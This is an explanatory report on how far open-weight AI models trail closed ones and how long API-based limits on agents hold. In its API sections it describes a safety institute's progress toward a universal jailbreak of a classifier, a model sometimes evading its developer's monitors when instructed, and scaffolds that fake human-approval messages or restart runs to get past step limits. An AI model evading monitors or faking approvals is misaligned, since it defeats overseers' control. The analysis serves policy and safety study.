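# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, and how long limits on AI agents imposed through an API can hold

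## Open weights, closed APIs and restraints on agents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's parameters stay with the developer, and everyone else uses the model through an interface on the developer's servers. This difference affects how far a developer can restrict AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human input. A company that sells a closed model can refuse a customer, block a kind of request or stop a run partway through. It can't restrict a comparable model that the same customer has downloaded from somebody else. How long one developer's limits on agents hold therefore depends partly on how soon a comparable open-weight model is released.

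How long API limits on agents can hold depends on how soon someone releases a downloadable model that is comparable at agent work, which is a harder standard than answering exam questions.

### Weights, and two ways of releasing them

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets the weights at great expense, but afterwards they are files that can be copied. Programs that run the calculation are free to download, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model.

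A developer makes an open-weight release by putting those files online for anyone to download. Many people call this "open source", but the formal definition of open-source AI also requires the recipe for the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. Open releases also differ in their licences and running costs. For reasons like these, a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, which Lambert (2026) recommends in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, treats openness as a gradient. Making the weights downloadable is the step on that gradient that matters most for restraints on agents, because anyone can then run the weights or train them further without the original training data or the developer's permission.

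Developers of closed models instead keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers to use the model. Customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program can call on another, in this case over the internet. The customer's program sends text and a key that identifies the account. The developer's server runs the model, returns the reply and bills by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the US company's most capable model in cybersecurity and biology, lists starting prices of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received.

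A model can also go from closed to open. Until its weights are published, its developer has as much control over it as any closed developer has over a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it would test the Chinese model Kimi K3 once the weights were released, which the developer had announced for the end of July 2026.

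### How a model becomes an agent

A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model replies with a command in an agreed format. The scaffold runs that command on the user's computer, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. This repeats until the model replies that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit its author set. Memory can be as simple as a file of notes that the scaffold loads at the start of each run.

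A basic scaffold is a short piece of code that anyone who can program can write, and many are free to download. Good scaffolds still help, but how much depends on the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a scaffold full of extra aids, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone with a minimal one. In a different game, a file for notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

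A developer therefore can't limit an agent's autonomy by keeping its own scaffold private, because customers will write their own. A scaffold built for a closed model also usually works with an open-weight one after small changes, so a company can reuse the software it built around a restricted agent to run an unrestricted one.

### The API chokepoint

Each turn of an agent's loop is a separate request, so an agent that runs two hundred commands through a closed model sends the developer roughly two hundred requests, typically with the transcript so far attached. The API chokepoint is the control a developer has over a closed model's use because every request passes through its servers. The developer can use this control to enforce an autonomy restraint, which is a limit on what its model may do unsupervised, for how long, or for whom.

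The bluntest control is to refuse service. Anthropic already barred customers in certain regions, including China, but found that companies from those regions were buying access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by excluding any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. How well such a rule works depends on how much the developer knows about who is behind an account.

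Some API providers check their customers' identities. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a physical government ID, a selfie or business documents before a customer can use certain models and features. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to return under a new name. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "certain capabilities", for reasons that include preventing abuse and meeting legal obligations.

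Developers can also filter what passes through an API. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced new classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average. The cybersecurity classifier comes close to a restraint on autonomy in the strict sense, because Anthropic designed it to cover "agentic hacking", in which a model carries out successive stages of an attack, such as scouting a network, finding a way in and moving from machine to machine. In Anthropic's tests the classifier stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round it. AISI did try, and within a brief first session it made progress towards a jailbreak (a way of defeating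 the safeguards) that would work universally. Fable 5.2, the current version, still has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas.

Monitoring, unlike filtering, can cover a whole run. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as going beyond the task it was given. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to, so monitoring is a partial control even when the developer has full control of the system. Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days by default, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

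A developer can reserve a model for selected users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to cyberdefenders and life scientists it has vetted. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified defenders more latitude than ordinary customers. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the public version, are the same underlying model, but they differ in what the service around the weights allows. That difference would disappear if the weights leaked.

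An API provider can also withdraw a model altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

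Limits on an agent's autonomy are harder to enforce through an API than limits on subjects or users. A server can refuse to continue a run after a set number of steps, or reject requests that describe tools. But the user's scaffold can save its notes and start a new run, and it can extract commands from ordinary text. Requiring a human to confirm each risky action works in the developer's own app, where the developer's code waits for the click. Over the API, the developer sees only a message saying that the action was approved, and a scaffold can send that message without any human involved. A developer that wants such a rule followed has to rely on monitoring or serve only customers it trusts.

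### Safety, capacity and the product

Many limits on closed models are not meant to prevent harm. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for about two weeks and then charge separately for it, because it expected demand to exceed its server capacity. It meant to restore the model to the plans "when sufficient capacity allows". When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on most plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it for the first week, according to a company statement in 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return as US lifts Anthropic’s export control*. A cap like that can stop an agent mid-task just as a safety rule could, since an agent working overnight uses far more tokens than a person chatting. But the cap can be lifted once the customer pays more or the company gets more chips, and it is weak evidence that a developer is willing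 to restrain autonomy.

Other limits serve a commercial purpose, often with a safety reason attached. Fable 5's classifiers also look for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says it worries that near-frontier abilities would spread without safeguards, but the classifiers also make it harder for a rival to copy what Anthropic sells. In its 2025 regional policy, Anthropic openly gives both kinds of reason: military and intelligence use, and the chance that Chinese companies will use Claude to develop their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

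The effect of a comparable open-weight model on a limit is more useful to examine than the developer's real motive for imposing it. A capacity cap still reduces the load on the developer's servers when people can get the same thing elsewhere, and reduces it even further. A block on agentic hacking is meant to keep an ability away from attackers, so it loses most of its purpose once they can download a model with that ability. How long a restraint can hold is therefore mainly a question about limits meant for safety.

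### What ends when the weights are out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model can run on machines the developer neither owns nor sees. According to AISI, the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Below is what remains of each control after publication.

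| Control at the API | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusing customers or regions | A licence can forbid the use, but the files still run |
| Identity checks | The developer can check its own customers; people with a copy need no account |
| Filters and monitoring | Present only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Human confirmation, caps on steps or tools | The author of the scaffold decides |
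| Reserving the model for selected users | Over |
| Withdrawal | The developer can close its own service and delete its own files; copies keep working |

Downloaded weights do keep one safeguard, the refusals the developer trained into the model. AISI calls these "often easily reversible" for someone who has the weights, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the sharing site Hugging Face has thousands of versions of advanced models from which users have deliberately removed the safety training.

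Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers also have a little control over how the models are used, and some may filter. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another or buy hardware to run the model. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using their developers' services.

Once a model's weights are published, the release cannot be undone, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep and copy them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, takes this as its starting point. One government order was enough to suspend Fable 5 worldwide because everyone reached the model through a service run by one company. An order against published weights can bind official download sites and hosting companies within the government's jurisdiction, and it can restrict what public bodies buy, but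 it does not affect private copies. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They add that the order's effect is unclear for models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs.

The permanence of an open-weight release is also much of its appeal. AISI points out that no provider can change or discontinue the model its users build on, and that they can run it without sending data to anyone. A hospital or a bank may want these properties, but a developer cannot offer them without also giving them to everyone else who has a copy.

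Each developer alone decides whether to publish its model's weights, as Transformer notes, so it matters who the developers are. Meta was an early and vocal advocate of open weights with its Llama models. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, mainly from Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reports in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has more parameters than any other open model. American companies are returning to the field. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tracks a new entrant from Amazon called Ergo.

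## How long a restraint can bind, in theory

The binding period of an autonomy restraint lasts until people can get elsewhere what it denies them. Suppose a developer has a closed model that can finish a two-day software job unsupervised, but sells it only with a limit that rules such jobs out. Call that level of ability C. A customer who wants C without the limit can wait for a rival to sell it or for someone to publish an open-weight model that reaches it.

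An open-weight release does not help the customer on its own. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 essay in Nathan Lambert's newsletter, lists three things that an open equivalent of a leading closed model needs: the published weights, a scaffold that suits the model, and the hardware and software to run it. The customer needs all three, so the last to arrive sets the date:

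open date = the latest of (weights reach C, running them becomes affordable, a working scaffold exists)

binding period = the earlier of (rival's date, open date) − the date the restraint starts

In an example with invented numbers, the restrained model goes on sale in month 0, and a rival starts selling C without the limit in month 5. Open weights reach C in month 7, a good scaffold for them appears in month 8, and the cost of running them falls to what the customer can pay in month 10. The open date is month 10, but the restraint binds for only five months because the rival sells C sooner. If the rival copies the limit, the restraint binds for ten months. If cheap hosting is also available from month 7, it binds for eight months, until the scaffold is ready. All three durations differ from the seven-month open-weight lag that a benchmark comparison would show.

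The affordability date also differs between customers. Interconnects guessed that a model with eight trillion parameters would need on the order of a hundred high-end chips, costing around $10,000 a day, and concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. A large company or an intelligence service could pay that on the first day, but a lone hobbyist would have to wait, so the restraint would bind the hobbyist for longer.

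### The rival that sells first

How likely is it that every closed rival holds back? A model from philosophy gives a rough idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want only the common good. The step's true value V is negative, but nobody knows this. Each member sees V plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. If each has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of N members acts is

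P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With V at −1 and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. If members decide independently, the probability that at least one takes the step is about 50% with four members, 58% with five and 82% with ten. For AI, the step would be selling C without a restraint. The more developers there are at the frontier, the sooner the restraint is expected to stop binding, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

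Real developers differ from this model in two ways that have opposite effects. They also want revenue, which raises p. But they read many of the same test results, so their errors are correlated, and a lone misjudgement is less likely than the formula implies. If one developer is too cautious, a competitor will probably sell the useful product anyway, but the others' caution doesn't undo a step that one developer was too bold in taking, and nothing can undo the publication of weights.

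Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if its own estimate of the value exceeds 1, instead of 0. Groups can also agree to wait. In mid-1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference in February 1975 could settle guidelines, and the pause held because the people able to break it had joined it.

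The best objection to the paper's argument, which the paper itself raises, is that much of what people now count as progress came from individuals who ignored their peers' disapproval. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer in the original paper that other pressures, such as deference to authority, may once have made independent action too rare, so that the curse happened to correct for them. On this account, the curse is still a real worry for AI companies, because their customers and competitors push them towards release.

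### When open weights reach C

The other date in the formula depends on how fast the cost of building a model at level C falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this in two steps. A given investment yields more computation as chips improve, and a given amount of computation yields higher performance as algorithms improve. The function f combines the two steps, so a developer that invests i gets performance p = f(i), and f(i) rises over time for every i.

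This has two effects, which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe first described for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Pilz and colleagues follow an ability, X, through three periods. The largest investor reaches it in the first, a mid-sized company in the second and an individual in the third, by which point the largest investor is well past it.

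Their figures for image recognition show how quickly this can happen. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms were halving the computation required every nine months, and the performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months, which fits the observed fall.

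If the cost halves every h months and a follower has 1/k of the leader's budget, the follower arrives h × log₂(k) months later. At the image-recognition rate, a follower with half the leader's budget is six and a half months behind, one with a tenth is about 22 months behind, and one with a thousandth is more than five years behind. Language models may well follow different rates. The calculation also assumes that budgets stay fixed and that everyone learns of new algorithms at the same time.

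Most of that wait disappears if the follower with half the leader's budget releases its weights. Someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget then only has to be able to run the model, instead of waiting five years for prices to fall. When open weights reach C therefore depends on the best-funded developer willing to publish, and hardly at all on what ordinary users could train themselves.

Pilz and colleagues expect the lag to widen if leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep new algorithms secret. They expect it to narrow where performance approaches a ceiling, because the leader's extra spending then improves performance only slightly and followers catch up.

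### Fixed and rolling restraints

A fixed restraint is tied to a level of ability, for example "no unsupervised agents at level C". It has an expiry date, even if nobody knows when, because C stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls. A rolling restraint is tied to a model's place in the release order, for example "we limit whichever model is our newest". It has no expiry date of that kind because it moves up with each release.

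Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unrestrained open-weight models run six months behind the developer's newest model, and the developer limits each new model for its first six months. On any given day, the public lacks unrestrained access to the last six months of progress. That falls to four months if the open-weight lag shrinks to four months, and to one month if a closed rival without the limit is only a month behind. A rolling restraint can become trivial without formally ending. It also only delays access to any particular ability, which will be available elsewhere within months.

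Current policies mix the two types. Anthropic's classifier against agentic hacking is a fixed restraint, because it targets a kind of task regardless of which model performs it. Reserving the fullest version of each new model for vetted users is closer to a rolling restraint.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. One that wants to stop novices from hacking a power grid has to restrict a fixed level of ability, and the number of people it must watch grows every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because of the traces in their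 soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls, though costly, could at least rely on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that controls tied to an absolute level of capability would cover smaller and smaller actors over time, perhaps eventually individual citizens, while controls tied to relative performance may stay workable for longer. But many of the harms people fear from agents depend on absolute capability. An agent that can take over a hospital's network can still do so after better agents exist.

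### When customers leave

Customers don't have to wait for an open-weight model to reach C. They can leave earlier for a weaker one if the restraint costs them enough. Let V be what the closed agent's work would be worth to a customer without the restraint, r the share of that value the restraint takes away, and P the price. Let v and p be the value and price of an unrestrained open agent, and s the cost of switching to it. The customer stays as long as

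(1 − r) × V − P ≥ v − p − s

With invented values of V = 100, P = 20, p = 5 and s = 20, the customer leaves once v exceeds 105 − 100r. An open agent that starts at a value of 40 and gains 10 a month matches the closed one in month 6.

| Share of value the restraint removes | Open agent's value when the customer leaves | Month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 80 | 4 |
| 4% | 101 | Just after 6 |

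The severe restraint drives this customer away when the open agent is barely half as good. With the mild one, the customer stays even after the open agent reaches parity. A customer who leaves in month 1.5 has only a mediocre agent that can't do the two-day job, so it still lacks C. But the developer has lost a sale and can no longer see what the customer is doing. Enough of these losses give the developer a reason to drop the restraint before any competitor reaches C.

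The same rule also affects users differently. A block on hacking gives an accountant no reason to switch, but it makes the restricted agent useless to an attacker, who then compares the open agent with having no agent at all and switches once v exceeds p + s, or 25 in this example. The people a restraint on misuse is aimed at therefore switch long before anyone else does.

In late 2025, s looked very large in practice. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Closed models handled 80% of the tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Customers often chose closed models even when an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue could not tell how much of this came from switching costs rather than trust in a brand, poor information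 or reluctance to use foreign models. OpenRouter also carried just under 1% of the market.

Newer data from a similar service show much more movement. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Among the thousands of teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that the share reached 56% in August, but only 14% of estimated spending. These figures cover only one company's customers, and Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every available measure of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Vercel's July shares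 also count open-weight models only when the companies that developed them serve them, so customers who switched to those models had moved from one company's API to another's.

The claim that most users never switch to open-weight models was fair in 2025. It is now doubtful when measured by volume of use, though most spending still goes to closed models. Whether customer loyalty keeps a restraint effective depends on the harm in question. A limit that covers most customers prevents most of the damage from accidents, such as an unsupervised agent deleting a company's records, even after open alternatives exist. Customer loyalty doesn't prevent deliberate attacks, because a small number of people with an open-weight agent can do the harm.

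### What the delay is worth

A restraint that expires in eight months may still be worth imposing. That depends partly on how much harm people could do with C beyond what they can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk. They apply it to open-weight models, comparing them with closed models or with older technology such as web search. Under their framework, an assessor identifies the threat and the attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the assumptions made. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete.

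They found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these easy for amateurs to produce and the harm had already occurred. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much weaker now that AISI has reported that two closed models in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since its testing began.

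By the same reasoning, each developer can observe that a rival is only slightly behind and conclude that lifting its own restraint would add little risk. If they all reason this way, they will all lift their restraints, and the total increase in risk may be more than any of them would have accepted in a single step. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not get developers to coordinate.

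The main reply to the claim that restraint is pointless is that delay gives other people time to prepare. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A restraint or a slower open release can make the buffer end later, and better forecasts can make it start earlier. In an invented example, utilities need nine months to fix their systems and a restraint binds for six. They will be three months late unless tests give a clear warning three months before the restrained model goes on sale.

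Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by when they interrupt harm. Avoidance makes attacks on infrastructure harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers. Defence makes these attacks fail, for instance by using AI to find and patch flaws. Remedy limits the damage when an attack succeeds, with measures like backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to leave time for this work.

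A few months may not be enough time to prepare. Interconnects called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed models and their open equivalents "a total blessing", but AISI's estimate for cyber abilities is only 4 to 7 months. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Software companies can ship a patch in days, but a small hospital may take years to replace an old system. The restraint also has to give defenders access to C, because otherwise they spend the binding period without the tool they need to prepare.

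Preparation may not work against some threats. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Toner concedes that progress may be too fast for her strategy, or that new techniques may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less hopeful that adaptation could protect society from losing control of AI systems.

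### The most capable agents

The remaining reply is that the newest agents may matter more than all the less capable ones. In an essay on the economics of open and closed models, Interconnects argued that people who depend on coding agents will keep paying for the best one, while businesses with narrow, predictable tasks move to open models that are good enough. Mozilla found that both open and closed models can handle tasks shorter than eight hours, but that for about four months only closed models can handle longer ones. Restraints on autonomy mainly affect those longer tasks.

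In the switching inequality, this means V is far above v for customers who need long runs, so they will tolerate a fairly heavy restraint before they leave. The larger a developer's lead, the stricter it can be without losing them. Strictness also costs the developer more with these customers, because they are its best-paying ones. In Vercel's figures for July, Anthropic collected more than 80% of all spending on coding agents.

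A lead of a few months can matter more than its size suggests when people compete directly. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and litigation, where a slightly better model can take most of the reward. Network defence is partly a contest of this kind. If defenders have the newest agent and attackers have the open equivalent of an older one, a rolling restraint can help even after C is public, provided the newer agent finds and fixes flaws before the older one can exploit them. Toner accepts that this can work "to some extent in some cases". It does little for an organisation that doesn't install the fixes, because a restraint stops protecting its old software as soon as any downloadable agent is good enough to break in, even if attackers still lack the latest model.

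## The lag measured by broad capability indices

Measuring how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones requires judging when two models are equally capable. This is hard because one may be better at mathematics and worse at programming, and nobody may have run both on the same tests. Broad capability indices deal with this by combining many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number for each model. On these indices, leading open-weight models since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind closed ones at release, though the figure depends heavily on how and when one measures it.

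### From many benchmarks to one score

Averaging raw scores is a poor way to compare models that took different tests, because 60% on a hard benchmark can mean more than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each test is at the same time as it estimates how able each test-taker is. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty b, and the probability of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference:

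P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The constant a sets how quickly P rises as ability exceeds difficulty.

Suppose a is 0.1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150. A model with an ability of 150 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 140 would score 73% and 27%. If testers ran a closed model only on the hard benchmark, where it scored 50%, and an open-weight model only on the easy one, where it scored 73%, the open-weight model would have the higher raw score. But solving the formula for θ gives an ability of 150 for the closed model and 140 for the open-weight one, so the closed model is 10 points ahead.

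Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties beforehand, so the software estimates them together with the models' abilities, finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Although each estimate depends on the other, the method works as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

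Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in this way. The index is based on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistics. The ECI treats each whole benchmark as a single task with its own difficulty and slope. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI fixed the arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

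The S-shaped curve is also why old benchmarks stop being useful. In the invented example, a rise in ability from 130 to 140 lifts the score on the easy benchmark from 50% to 73%. A rise from 170 to 180 lifts it only from 98% to 99%, which is too little to tell two models apart. An index can continue to compare newer models by adding harder benchmarks and linking them to the old ones through models tested on both.

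### Points and months

On a plot of the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, the vertical distance between the two rising lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months. For a given gap, the lag is shorter when scores rise faster. An 8-point gap is an eight-month lag if the best closed score rises by one point a month, but only a four-month lag if it rises by two.

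When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, meaning the length of task a model can complete. By that rule, a model 8 points behind would manage tasks about a third as long, but the rule may no longer hold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that capability scores have no natural unit, so the same history can look like a straight line or an exponential curve depending on the scale.

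Epoch also refits the whole index as new results come in, which can shift the scores of old models. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 shrank from about six points in the October 2025 data to less than three in the May 2026 data.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar result from a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination (test material getting into training data) barely changed the ranking of models (agreement of 0.998). But it changed the spacing between models enough to move the price index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total measured fall in prices of 0.73.

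A lag in months is safer because it depends mainly on the order of the models. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change which closed model first matched the open one. How long a restraint binds is also measured in months. However, the closed frontier rises in steps, so a slightly different score can put an open-weight model on a different step and change its lag by months.

### Epoch AI's estimates

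In a November 2024 report, Epoch estimated the lag at about a year, much longer than its recent estimates. Its main example was Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, which came out in July 2024 and roughly matched GPT-4, released in March 2023.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points on the index, with an interval of 0 to 14, and it had sometimes closed completely. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B, which had earlier illustrated a lag of more than a year, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

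Both descriptions of Llama can be right. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the frontier didn't rise much beyond GPT-4 in this period because OpenAI was working on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. An open-weight model could therefore take 16 months to reach GPT-4's level and still be only a little behind the frontier when it got there.

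The most recent general estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months and the average gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day, then averaged the results.

The measured lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, already five months old by then, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up on best estimates alone, but both scores are uncertain by several points in either direction. Epoch's rule counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated fits to resampled data. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average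 lag rose from four months to six.

The six-month figure seems closer to what most people mean by catching up. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is better read as the earliest point at which open-weight models had plausibly caught up.

Epoch describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the difference is half a month, well within the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch had also changed how it averaged the lag. The increase could also be understated, because in October 2025 some new open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, had too few test results for a score, and Epoch thought the gap at that moment looked larger than it was.

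Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings up to late October 2026, has no newer estimate for general capability, but it lists longer lags on narrower tests, with about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photos and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

### When the tests change

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes the widely quoted Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. The company changes the benchmarks as models master them, so scores from different versions are not comparable. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

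In October 2026, a change in the version of Artificial Analysis' index moved an open-weight model from near the top to well behind within four days. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model a score of 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, which placed it fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. The developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before.

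On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index. K3.1 Pro now scored 46, while Opus 5.5 still had 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The change of test alone widened the gap between K3.1 Pro and the best closed model from 3 points to 12.

Artificial Analysis had removed GDPval-AA, a test on which K3.1 Pro ranked third, from its index and added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks with a weight of 15%. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on those tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The company had also replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, with a refined version. K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 9 percentage points on the old version and by 31 on the new one. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train their models towards the questions.

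Yet K3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored 67%, up from 13% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. On CritPt, a physics test, the score rose from 23% to 25%. A single index combines these uneven gains into one rise of 11 points.

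Item response theory shares this problem with weighted averages, since its basic form assumes that one ability explains every score. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to fix this by giving each model four abilities instead of one. When a restraint on agents covers a particular task, an open-weight model can match a closed one at that task months before or after it catches up overall.

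### Raschka's series

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability, made by applying item response theory to results from the company's tests. Its scale is meant to stay consistent so that people can compare models released years apart.

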